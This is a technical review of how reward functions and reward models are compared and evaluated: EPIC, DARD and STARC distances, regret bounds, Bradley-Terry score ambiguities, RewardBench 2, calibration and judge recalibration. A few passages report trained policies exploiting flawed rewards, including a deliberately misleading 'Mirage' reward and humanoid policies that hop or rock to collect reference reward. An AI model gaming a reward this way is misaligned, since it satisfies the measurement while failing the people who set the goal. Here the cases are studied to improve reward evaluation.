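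### What a small distance guarantees

Regret is the value lost, by the true reward, from following one policy when a better one was available. Gleave and colleagues prove that if an agent follows the best policy for R₂ when the true reward is R₁, then

regret ≤ 16K · ‖R₁‖₂ · D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R₁‖₂ measures the overall size of the rewards, and K measures how well the coverage distribution matches what the optimal policies do. If a policy makes some transition 50 times as often at some step as the coverage distribution includes it, K has to be at least 50. The theorem applies even to environments with new dynamics, as long as the coverage distribution includes the transitions that occur there.

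The theorem shows that regret shrinks to zero as the distance does, but the bound is loose. In the earlier example with 400 transitions, uniform coverage gives each transition a weight of 1/400. If a policy is certain to make a particular transition at some step, K is 400. With γ = 0.9 and a reward size of 1, the bound is 64,000 times the distance. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, every policy's value lies between −10 and 10, so regret cannot exceed 20. The bound therefore adds no information unless the distance is below about 0.0003, and only experiments can justify using larger EPIC distances.

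### EPIC in practice

Gleave and colleagues first tried EPIC on pairs of reward functions whose relationship they knew. In PointMass, an agent accelerates left or right on a line and tries to reach the centre. One reward function gives 1 near the centre and 0 elsewhere, and another is a shaped version of it. EPIC gave a distance below 0.001 between these two equivalent functions, while two alternative methods gave 0.58 and 0.56. One searches for the closest equivalent reward function, but the search was inaccurate. The other correlates the returns of whole episodes, which fails when episodes start in different places, because shaping shifts each return by the potential of its starting state.

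"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" compares two reward functions, Path and Cliff, on a grid of nine squares. If every move succeeds, both have the same optimal policy, so comparing rollouts of the trained policies could wrongly treat the two functions as equivalent. If the agent may slip, the best policy for Cliff takes a detour, accepting a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of a penalty of 4. EPIC distinguishes the two functions, with a distance of 0.27 between them.

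A harder test used PointMaze, where an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. The researchers trained reward functions by four methods and added a fifth reward function, Mirage, designed to make the distance misleading. Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. They measured each distance with three coverage distributions, taken from an agent moving at random, an expert, and a mixture of the two. They then trained policies on each reward function and scored them by the true reward, where higher (less negative) is better.

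| Reward function | Distance, random coverage | Distance, expert coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | True return after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
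| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The four learned rewards rank in the same order under all three coverage distributions, and the two with small distances produced much better policies. The policies did about as well when the researchers moved the wall. But with random coverage, Mirage appears closer to the true reward than any learned reward, and with expert coverage it appears practically identical to the true reward. Policies trained on Mirage failed almost as badly as the worst in the table. The random agent and the expert rarely go near the false goal, but an agent trained on Mirage has an incentive to seek it. The mixed distribution worked because it contains runs that get around the wall and then wander.

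The same thing could happen with a real learned reward whose errors lie where neither ordinary nor good behaviour reaches. Gleave and colleagues note that any method that tests a reward model only from the outside, including the rollout method, gives information only about the transitions it visits. They recommend covering all plausible transitions.

### Transitions that cannot happen

A drawback of EPIC is that, to canonicalise the step from x to y, it averages over the rewards for going from each of these states to every other state, even when the transition is impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward function has had no data about such an event, so it may assign it any reward, and that arbitrary value then affects the canonical reward of ordinary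 transitions.

In a simulation where an agent has to avoid bouncing balls, rewards on impossible transitions distorted EPIC distance. One reward function matched a shaped version of the true reward on every possible transition and returned random noise on impossible ones. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.64, close to the 0.71 of unrelated rewards. A learned reward function had a distance of 0.69, although policies trained on it did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward. When a similar model was also trained on impossible transitions, the distance fell to 0.014.

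Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to sample next states that can follow the current ones. It gave the ordinary learned reward a distance of 0.028. In a second simulation, with a robot arm, EPIC put a reward learned from preferences closer to the true reward than one learned from labels (0.165 against 0.182), even though policies trained on the preference-based reward earned 33 and those trained on the label-based reward earned 82. DARD correctly placed the label-based reward closer to the true one.

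Whether EPIC was wrong about the noisy reward function depends on whether a new environment could make some of the impossible transitions possible. DARD assumes the dynamics will stay similar. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works badly when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, as in robotics with very short time steps, because the differences it measures are mostly noise.

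Missing data causes a related problem. A grid of 100 squares has at least 10,000 pairs of a starting square and a next square, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of these moves. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that EPIC's usual estimate still divides by the full number of transitions. In the example with x and y, suppose the data lack the step from y to x. If we leave its reward out of the sums but divide by the same numbers, the canonical reward for going from x to y becomes 2.25, although the true reward is zero everywhere.

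Nyanhongo and colleagues simulated this with eight states and random potentials. With complete data, shaping the reward did not change a transition's canonical reward. The canonical reward varied with a standard deviation of 2.84 when a third of the transitions were missing, and 7.36 when 77% were missing. Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) adds four more averages to the canonical form, chosen so that shaping cancels and most of the terms involve transitions that the data are likely to contain. They report that it outperformed EPIC and DARD when data were sparse, including at recognising which agent a learned reward came from. Their theoretical comparison assumes that the data contain nearly all the transitions possible under the environment's dynamics, so it doesn't cover a dataset that is simply too small.

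### STARC

EPIC and DARD remove scaling and potential shaping but not S′-redistribution, which moves reward between possible next states while keeping its expected value. Skalse and colleagues designed Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) to remove all three. STARC is a family of distances with the same three steps:

1. Canonicalise: apply a linear function that maps two reward functions to the same result exactly when they differ only by shaping and S′-redistribution.
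2. Normalise: divide the result by its size, unless it is zero everywhere.
3. Measure: take a distance between the two normalised results.

One way to do the first step is to choose any fixed policy π, such as acting at random, and compute

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s),

where S′ is the random next state and V(s) is the value of following π from s. This is how much better it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start. Averaging over S′ removes redistribution. Shaping by Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s), which cancels the potentials in the reward.

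In the one-step decision, the value of acting at random is the average reward. Subtracting it turns (0, 1, 2) into (−1, 0, 1) and (0, 10, 20) into (−10, 0, 10), and dividing each result by its length makes them identical. For (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 10), the L2 distance after normalising is 0.43, double the Pearson distance of 0.21, because the two distances are the same measurement on different scales.

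Skalse and colleagues prove two properties of every STARC distance. To state them, let J₁(π) be the value of policy π under R₁, and let the range of R₁ be the difference between the highest and lowest values that any policy can get. A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that whenever R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (range of R₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

So if the distance is small, any switch between policies that doesn't lower expected reward under R₂ loses at most a small fraction of the range of R₁. This holds for any pair of policies, not only optimal ones. A distance is complete if it also has a lower bound of the same form, meaning that for some positive constant L, at least one such switch loses at least L · (range of R₁) · d under R₁. A large distance then guarantees that some switch loses a large fraction of the range of R₁ without lowering expected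 reward under R₂.

If two distances are both sound and complete, each is always between some fixed multiples of the other. Skalse and Abate conclude that we should not expect to improve significantly on STARC. That is true of guarantees of this type, but two distances can stay within fixed multiples of each other and still disagree about which of two learned rewards is better. For example, one might put the learned rewards at 0.1 and 0.2 from the true reward, and the other at 0.3 and 0.2. Each value in the second pair is between one and three times the corresponding value in the first.

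### Why EPIC has a regret bound but is not sound

Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is not sound, even though they also prove a more general version of its regret bound. These results are consistent because the bound limits regret relative to the size of the rewards, ‖R₁‖₂, while soundness requires a limit relative to the range of values that policies can achieve. That range can be tiny even when the rewards are huge.

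For example, suppose an agent chooses once between actions a and b. Each action leads to x or y with equal probability, and then the task ends.

| | a, then x | a, then y | b, then x | b, then y | Expected reward of a | Expected reward of b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R₁ | 101 | −99 | 99 | −101 | 1 | −1 |
| R₂ | 99 | −101 | 101 | −99 | −1 | 1 |

The two reward functions rank the actions in opposite orders, but their correlation over these four transitions is 0.9998 and their EPIC distance is 0.01. An agent that follows R₂ when R₁ is true loses 2, which is the most it could lose. EPIC's bound still holds easily because 2 is tiny compared with rewards of around 100. STARC averages over x and y first, which leaves (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the distance between them is the largest possible.

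Skalse and colleagues argue that the range is the right comparison, because what matters is the share of the possible gain that an agent loses. This is convincing for a known environment. But suppose that after deployment action a leads to x 60% of the time, while b still has even chances. The expected rewards of a and b become 21 and −1 under R₁, and 19 and 1 under R₂. Both reward functions now favour a, so the small EPIC distance, which doesn't depend on any particular dynamics, describes the situation better than the large STARC distance, which was computed for the old environment. Skalse and colleagues reply that an evaluator can compute STARC with the new dynamics, which works if the evaluator knows what they will be.

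They also criticise DARD because it has no proven regret bound and can still depend on impossible transitions. In their example, three states follow each other in a cycle whatever the agent does. All policies are therefore equally good, but DARD can give two reward functions a positive distance because they differ on transitions that never occur.

### How well the distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues tested whether these guarantees matter in practice by comparing 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. For each pair they computed the regret of optimal policies and 223 measures, most of them combinations of a canonicalisation, a normalisation and a distance. When the normalisation and the distance both used the L2 norm, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC.

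The choice of norm mattered more than the choice of canonicalisation. Combining EPIC's canonicalisation with norms that use only the largest entry reduced the correlation from 0.778 to 0.052. STARC's correlation rose to 0.873 with the L1 norm, which adds up absolute values instead of squares. STARC's canonicalisation beat EPIC's in 40 of 42 combinations of norms, so its advantage doesn't depend on one particular combination. But these results come from random rewards in small random environments, which are unlike learned rewards, whose errors tend to be concentrated where data were scarce.

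In larger environments, distances have to be estimated from samples, and the estimates can be far off. Skalse and colleagues tested this on Reacher, a simulated robot arm. They estimated a distance of about 0.9 between the true reward and a shaped version of it, though the actual distance is 0. The estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward, so the order was still right. They suggest that the method turns all noise into positive distance. This would explain the 0.9 but not the 1.71, which is too low, because a reward and its negative are exactly 2 apart on this scale. Both errors could instead arise because noise weakens the correlation and so pulls every estimate towards 1.41, the distance between unrelated rewards. Either way, a reader can't tell from an estimate of 0.9 whether two rewards differ without knowing what the same procedure gives for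 an equivalent pair.

STARC also takes more computation. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that calculating V can take about as much work as learning a policy, the step that direct comparison was supposed to avoid.

### When there is no true reward

All these distances need a second reward function to compare with, and outside benchmarks there usually isn't one. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compare a reward function with a person's rankings instead. The person ranks trajectories, or gambles over trajectories, and the reward function ranks the same items by expected return. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is the agreement between the two rankings:

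(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs on which they agree, Q is the number on which they disagree, and X and Y are the numbers of pairs tied in only one of the rankings. It ranges from −1 to 1. Positive scaling doesn't change it, and neither does potential shaping if all the items have the same distribution of starting states.

In their example, a self-driving car can complete its trip, stay parked or crash, with returns of 10, 0 and −50. They add a gamble with a 90% chance of completing the trip and a 10% chance of crashing. Its expected return is 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would presumably rather stay parked. Someone with that preference who otherwise agreed with the ranking would order one of the six pairs differently, giving a coefficient of 0.67. Changing the return for a crash to −100 lowers the gamble's expected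 return to −1 and raises the coefficient to 1.

Without the gamble, the coefficient would be 1 for both reward functions, because they put the three certain outcomes in the same order. The coefficient can detect errors in the sizes of the gaps only if the person ranks gambles, and the gambles must be well chosen to reveal a particular error. Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners who chose between reward functions for a simple simulated task. Access to it raised their rate of choosing rewards that led to good policies by 41%, and 82% of them preferred having it. These results show that the coefficient helps people choose, but they come from few participants and only one task.

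Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, object that pairwise agreement may not distinguish an excellent reward model from a moderately good one. To compute their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), they take pairs of preferred and rejected trajectories, train a policy to imitate the rejected ones, and then move it in steps towards the preferred ones. In theory, each step raises the policy's true value, so the policies can be ranked without knowing the true reward. PPAC is the rank correlation between this ranking and the ranking of the same policies by their value under the reward model.

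The method assumes that all preferred trajectories come from a single expert who acts optimally, and all rejected ones from a single worse policy. Human preference data rarely fit this assumption. Wang and colleagues report that PPAC judged reward models more accurately than existing measures in grid worlds and a continuous control task. But all the policies lie on a path from the rejected behaviour to the expert's, so a reward like Mirage could get a perfect score if none of them went near the false goal.

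### Does a smaller distance mean a better-trained policy?

Recent experiments have given conflicting results on this. In *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that reward an agent according to how well an image of the scene matches a written goal. The fine-tuning trained the models to respect simple regularities, such as giving mirror images of a balanced pole the same reward. The EPIC distance from the true reward fell in all four environments, with the largest drop from 0.43 to 0.28 and the smallest from 0.34 to 0.31, and policies learned faster. This is encouraging, but both improvements followed from the same fine-tuning, and four before-and-after comparisons can't show that one predicts the other.

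*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) examined systems in which a language model writes a reward function as code, trains a policy on it, and revises the code based on the results. It measured the EPIC distance between the best reward from each round and the task's reference reward. The generated rewards were much closer to the reference than random rewards were. On ten robot-arm tasks, their average distances were about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On four movement tasks, they were 0.3 to 0.45, compared with 0.74. Within this range, however, distance did not predict which rewards led to higher benchmark scores. The pooled rank correlations were −0.08 and +0.08, though correlations on individual tasks reached 0.4 in either direction.

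This counts against using EPIC to choose among rewards that are all moderately close to a reference. It is consistent with the regret bound, which permits large regret at distances like 0.2. EPIC might still be able to identify a badly wrong reward, since the study compared only the best reward from each round.

The study could also have missed a relationship because it took its coverage from competent policies, the kind of coverage that made Mirage look identical to the true reward. A policy in training spends much of its time in states that a competent one avoids. Narrow coverage isn't always a problem, since expert coverage still ranked the four learned rewards in PointMaze correctly, but broader coverage would make the test fairer.

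Benchmark scores depend on how much a policy learns in limited training, but EPIC is designed to ignore some differences that affect learning. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) describes a navigation task in which shaping adds a reward of at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal and 0.5 for a step into lava. These differences even out over a whole episode, so the shaped and unshaped rewards are equivalent and their EPIC distance is 0. An agent that has only learned to value immediate rewards would still walk into the lava.

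A low distance from the reference reward is also informative about quality only if the reference itself is good. In a separate set of humanoid robot tasks, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found nine trained policies that earned more than 75% of the reference reward for walking or crawling, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place and earned comparable rewards. A learned reward at distance 0 from that reference would have the same flaw.

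## What can be read from a reward model's score?

When chatbot developers have no reference reward for comparison, they use a reward model's scores directly. They average the scores, set a pass mark or keep the highest-scoring response. Whether these uses make sense depends on how much of the score the training data determine.

### The constant on each prompt

Each training example consists of a prompt x, a response that a grader chose and a response that the grader rejected. If r(x, y) is the score of response y, Bradley-Terry training minimizes the average of

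log(1 + e^(−g)), where g = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected).

If we add a number C(x) to the score of every response to prompt x, both scores in g rise by C(x), so g and the loss don't change. This holds even if C(x) differs from prompt to prompt, so no amount of data of this kind can determine it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility.

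Suppose models A and B answer the same two prompts, and a response passes if it scores above 0. The second row adds 4 to every score on prompt 1 and subtracts 2 from every score on prompt 2.

| | Prompt 1: A, B | Prompt 2: A, B | Mean: A, B | Passes: A, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original scores | 2, −1 | 1, 3 | 1.5, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Shifted scores | 6, 3 | −1, 1 | 2.5, 2 | 1, 2 |

Both rows fit the training data equally well. In both, graders should prefer A's response 95% of the time on prompt 1 and 12% of the time on prompt 2. A's mean is also 0.5 above B's in both rows, because the models answer the same prompts and the constants cancel. But the shift changes which model passes more often, from A to B. The means would not be comparable if A had answered only prompt 1 and B only prompt 2. A's mean would then be 2 and B's 3 with the original scores, but 6 and 1 with the shifted ones.

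A trained reward model does produce a particular constant for each prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that a single network computes the scores for all prompts and responses, whereas the classical model gives each competitor a separate free score. The constants therefore come from how the network generalizes, and the comparisons never test them. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with code, which provides no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's.

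One remedy is to subtract the score of a fixed reference response to the same prompt, as *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) does. This cancels C(x), and a score above 0 then means that graders would probably prefer the response to the reference. The paper subtracts the reference score because it then applies a nonlinear function to the scores, and the output of any such function depends on C(x). In the example, applying the logistic function to each score before averaging gives A the higher mean with the original scores (0.81 against 0.61) and B the higher mean with the shifted ones (0.84 against 0.63).

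### What sets the unit

The loss depends on the size of the gaps in score, but as with comparisons of trajectories, each gap reflects the graders' consistency as well as the difference in quality. If graders' errors are typically twice as large for poems as for code, the same difference in quality produces half the gap in score for poems. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the common practice is to learn only the scores and leave out this variation in how graders evaluate responses.

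The choice of assumed curve changes the ratios of gaps between scores as well as their unit. Suppose graders prefer one response to a reference 75% of the time, and another 99.9%. On the logistic curve, the second is 6.3 times as far ahead of the reference as the first. With normally distributed errors, it is 4.6 times as far ahead.

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, which gives little information about the size of the gap. If ten graders judged a pair and seven preferred A, the best-fitting gap would be log(7/3), or 0.85. With a single label for A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.05 at 3 and 0.00005 at 10. No finite gap fits best, so something other than the label has to limit it, such as regularisation, which penalizes extreme values. A penalty of 0.1g² makes the best gap 1.2, and a penalty of 0.01g² makes it 2.8. With the same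 label, the first penalty implies that graders would prefer A 76% of the time, and the second implies 94%.

A real network also learns from other pairs. If similar pairs have conflicting labels, large score gaps increase the training loss, so the scale starts to reflect real disagreement. How well this works depends on which pairs the network treats as similar. ResponseRank instead uses extra information about the strength of each preference.

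### What each evaluation ignores

In best-of-N selection, a system generates N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores affects which response it keeps, but other uses of the scores depend on more than their order.

| Evaluation | Changes to the scores that don't affect it |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy within each prompt, best-of-N selection | any monotone transformation, even a different one for each prompt |
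| Which of two models has the higher mean on the same prompts | a constant for each prompt, and one positive factor for all scores |
| Average margin between chosen and rejected responses | a constant for each prompt |
| Predicted preference probabilities | a constant for each prompt |
| One model's mean score, or its pass rate at a fixed mark | none of these |

Accuracy is therefore the safest of these to report, but it says nothing about whether the gaps are the right size.

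### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used accuracy test for reward models. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. In every domain except ties, a reward model scores four responses, only one of which is right, so random scoring gets 25%. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

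The ties domain covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the margin between right and wrong should exceed the spread among the right answers. Suppose two right answers score 5 and 4, and a wrong one scores 2. The margin is 2 and the spread is 1, so the model passes. If the scores were 9, 4 and 2, the order would be the same but the spread would be 5, and the model would fail. This part of the benchmark therefore uses cardinal information, but adding a constant to all the scores or multiplying them by a positive factor doesn't change the result.

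Malik and colleagues then checked whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is for best-of-N selection. They used each of 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to each question from seven other tests. The correlation between the benchmark score and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87. A strong correlation makes sense because accuracy and best-of-N selection both depend only on how the reward model ranks responses to the same prompt.

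The results for reinforcement learning were much weaker. Malik and colleagues trained a language model with 17 of the reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. Very poor reward models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models. Some of the highest-scoring reward models often failed to improve the language model. The researchers attribute this mainly to these reward models having started from a different base model than the one being trained. Results also suffered when the prompts used to train the reward model differed from those used in PPO. The researchers advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model rather than download the model. Errors in the sizes of the gaps between scores can also affect training without changing accuracy, but this experiment didn't isolate that effect.

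*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found a similar mismatch in creative writing. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs than judges that answered immediately, but the immediate judges trained better writers in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and another AI model rated the writers, so the result doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge worse to train with.

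### Calibration

Calibration tests what accuracy ignores. A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often graders actually prefer each response. If Y is 1 when a grader prefers the first response and 0 otherwise, and q is the predicted probability of this, then calibration means

E[Y | q] = q.

If a reward model is calibrated, graders prefer the first response in 70% of the pairs where it predicts 70%. Doubling every score doesn't change accuracy, but it turns a prediction of 73% into 88%, so it can ruin calibration.

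Calibration holds only on average. Suppose a judge predicts 70% for two equally common kinds of pair, and the true rates are 90% and 50%. The judge is calibrated, but a reward model trained on its predictions would give both kinds a gap of 0.85, when the correct gaps are 2.2 and 0. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) therefore warns that treating even a calibrated judge's answers as human ones can move the fitted reward away from what people want.

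With more than two responses, there are several kinds of calibration. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) study label ranking, where a model predicts a probability for every possible order of a set of items. They prove that a model with calibrated probabilities for full rankings also has calibrated probabilities for pairs and for top places, but that the converse does not hold. In one of their examples, all six orders of three items are equally likely, but a model gives probability 1/3 to each of the orders 1-2-3 and 3-2-1, and 1/12 to each of the other four. The model correctly predicts 50% for every pair, but it gives item 2 a 1/6 chance of coming first, when the true chance is 1/3. Checking only pairs would miss this error, which matters when choosing the best of three.

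Thies and colleagues also measured calibration for reward models on RewardBench 2, leaving out the ties domain. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This correlation was strongest for focus and safety, and weakest for mathematics and precise instruction following. The formula in their appendix computes each response's probability by dividing its score by the sum of the four scores. For ordinary Bradley-Terry scores, this is correct only if the scores are exponentiated first, since otherwise adding a constant to all four would change the probabilities.

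### Why recalibration cannot fix selection

When a language model acts as a judge, the level of its ratings depends heavily on the instructions. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two judges graded solutions to mathematics problems under different instructions, including a scale from 0 to 7 and a right-or-wrong verdict. Despite the different scales, the rankings had correlations above 0.9 across instructions when averaged over 64 ratings per solution. People therefore often recalibrate a judge by collecting some human ratings and fitting a function f that converts the judge's ratings into human ones.

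Recalibrating with a strictly increasing function f cannot change which response ranks first on a prompt. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the judge's ratings of the n responses, and let S_k be the highest. For any other response j, if S_k > S_j then f(S_k) > f(S_j), and if S_k = S_j then f(S_k) = f(S_j). Response k therefore still ranks first, with the same ties. Isotonic regression, a common recalibration method, requires only that f never decreases, so it can create new ties but can't put a lower-rated response above a higher-rated one.

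In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 rated four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings across all responses, which many developers would accept, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Picking the response GPT-5 rated highest achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would achieve over picking at random.

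The overall correlation was higher because most of the variation in scores (74% for the judge and 81% for the reference) was between prompts. If all the responses to a hard prompt are poor, a judge can raise the overall correlation by giving them all low scores, which doesn't help anyone choose among them. In a Bradley-Terry reward model, differences between prompts also include the arbitrary C(x), which makes an overall correlation even harder to interpret.

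Landesberg then recalibrated five judges with isotonic regression. Their overall correlation with the reference rose by about 23% on average, but the share of the possible improvement they achieved fell by 0.3 percentage points. Adding response length to the recalibration can change the order of responses, because two responses with the same rating may get different values. Adding length raised the share by 2.6 points, but the judges agreed less often with the reference about which of two responses was better.

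Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different ratings, and in two thirds of pairs it gave both responses the same one. When it compared responses directly in a separate test with two candidates, the share rose from 21% to 61%. But in small tests with four candidates, comparing every pair did worse than rating each response. These figures measure agreement with the reference ratings, which are only a stand-in for true quality.

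Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, propose a recalibration method for judges whose ratings are ordinal. It replaces a judge's rating j by

g(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j)),

where F_J(j) is the share of the judge's ratings at or below j, and F_H⁻¹ finds the human rating with the same share at or below it. Suppose that the judge gives 20% of responses a 3, 30% a 4 and 50% a 5, while people give 20% a 1, 30% a 3 and 50% a 5. The method then turns 3 into 1, 4 into 3, and leaves 5 as it is. Any monotone relabelling of the judge's scale would give the same result, because F_J depends only on order.

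Across five datasets with ratings from 1 to 5, the method reduced the typical error from about 0.77 points to 0.53 and brought the distribution of ratings closer to the human one. The median rank correlation with human ratings, pooled over all the methods tested, was 0.494 both before and after recalibration. A good match between the distributions is weak evidence of a good judge, because random ratings could also be mapped onto the human distribution almost perfectly and would still be useless for choosing between responses.

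### Ratings from separate arenas

In an arena, a leaderboard built from head-to-head comparisons of whole models, the arbitrary constant is the same for every model, so each arena needs a convention for its zero. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark of emotional support conversations, converts the fitted score θ into a rating in the style of chess:

rating = 1500 + 400(θ − mean θ) / log 10.

A rating of 1500 therefore means average among the models in that arena. Suppose model X has strength 1 and its two opponents have strengths 0 and −1. In another arena, model Y has strength 2 on the same scale, and its two opponents have strengths 3 and 4. X gets a rating of 1674 and Y gets 1326. X's rating is 348 points higher, yet Y would beat X 73% of the time.

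The data can determine the differences between models only if comparisons link the models, directly or through others. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) states this condition as a requirement that the network of comparisons be connected. If two arenas used the same judge and had one model in common, an evaluator could align their scales at that model. With different judges, one shared model isn't enough, because a more consistent judge produces larger gaps between scores. Two shared models of different strength could fix both the zero and the unit, provided that the judges agreed about quality and differed only in consistency. Raychev and colleagues, whose judges each produced a separate set of ratings, therefore warn against treating those ratings as one numerical scale.

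### Combining several reward models

Developers often want one score that combines qualities such as helpfulness and safety. Since each reward model has its own zero and unit, they commonly convert its scores to z-scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026), for example, combines between 2 and 16 rewards this way, with various weights. Z-scores stay the same when a positive affine transformation is applied to all of a reward model's scores, but they rely on other assumptions.

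The standard deviation used to rescale a reward model's scores must not include variation in the arbitrary constants between prompts. If scores typically vary by 1 within a prompt but the constants vary by 10 between prompts, the overall standard deviation is about 10. Dividing by it shrinks the differences between responses to about a tenth of a unit, so the reward model has little influence on which response is chosen. Subtracting each prompt's mean score before computing the standard deviation avoids this. Hamidieh and colleagues centre rewards within each prompt when they estimate how to combine policies, since a term that depends only on the prompt doesn't affect which policy is best.

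Equal weights on z-scores also assume that an improvement of one standard deviation is equally valuable for every quality. Suppose response P beats Q by 1 point on helpfulness, Q beats P by 1 point on safety, and the standard deviation of helpfulness is 1. On everyday prompts, where nearly all responses are safe, the standard deviation of safety might be 0.5. Q's safety advantage is then 2 standard deviations, P's helpfulness advantage is 1, and Q gets the higher total score. If the developer adds many dangerous requests to the dataset and the standard deviation of safety rises to 2, Q's advantage falls to 0.5 and P scores higher, even though neither the two responses nor anyone's view of safety has changed.

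Finally, adding z-scores lets a large surplus on one quality make up for a failure on another. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* proposes limiting this by subtracting the reference response's score from each reward, then taking log σ of the result before adding. Suppose one response scores 4 and −1 relative to the reference on two reward models, and another scores 1 and 1. The first response has the higher plain sum, 3 to 2. Adding the logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities of beating the reference on each quality, which gives 0.26 for the first response and 0.53 for the second.

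## When does rescaling a reward change the model it trains?

Two systems can use the same reward model but depend on different properties of its scores. Suppose a language model gives one of three responses to a prompt, each with equal probability, and a reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. Best-of-4 selection samples four responses and returns the one with the highest score, so it returns the top response with probability 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80%. Squaring the scores to 0, 1 and 4 doesn't change this probability. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) trains a model to imitate best-of-N selection, and squaring doesn't change its objective either, because the objective depends only on how the rewards rank the responses.

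Reinforcement learning depends on more than the ranking. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the model as it was before this training. They look for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y is a response drawn from π, and the KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over such responses. It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

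π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*.

| Scores | Best-of-4 | Penalized training, β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.01, 0.19, 0.80 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 |
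| 0, 2, 4 (doubled) | 0.01, 0.19, 0.80 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.87 |
| 0, 1, 4 (squared) | 0.01, 0.19, 0.80 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.94 |

Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change π*, because it multiplies every exponential by the same number and Z cancels it. Doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β, since r and β enter the formula only as r/β. A reader therefore can't learn much from a reported β of 0.1 without knowing the scale of the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) notes that developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target. In that case, multiplying the reward by a positive constant doesn't change the best policy.

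No choice of β can undo the squaring. With scores 0, 1 and 2, the log of the ratio between the top and bottom probabilities is twice the log of the ratio between the middle and bottom ones, for any β. Squaring the scores to 0, 1 and 4 changes that factor from two to four.

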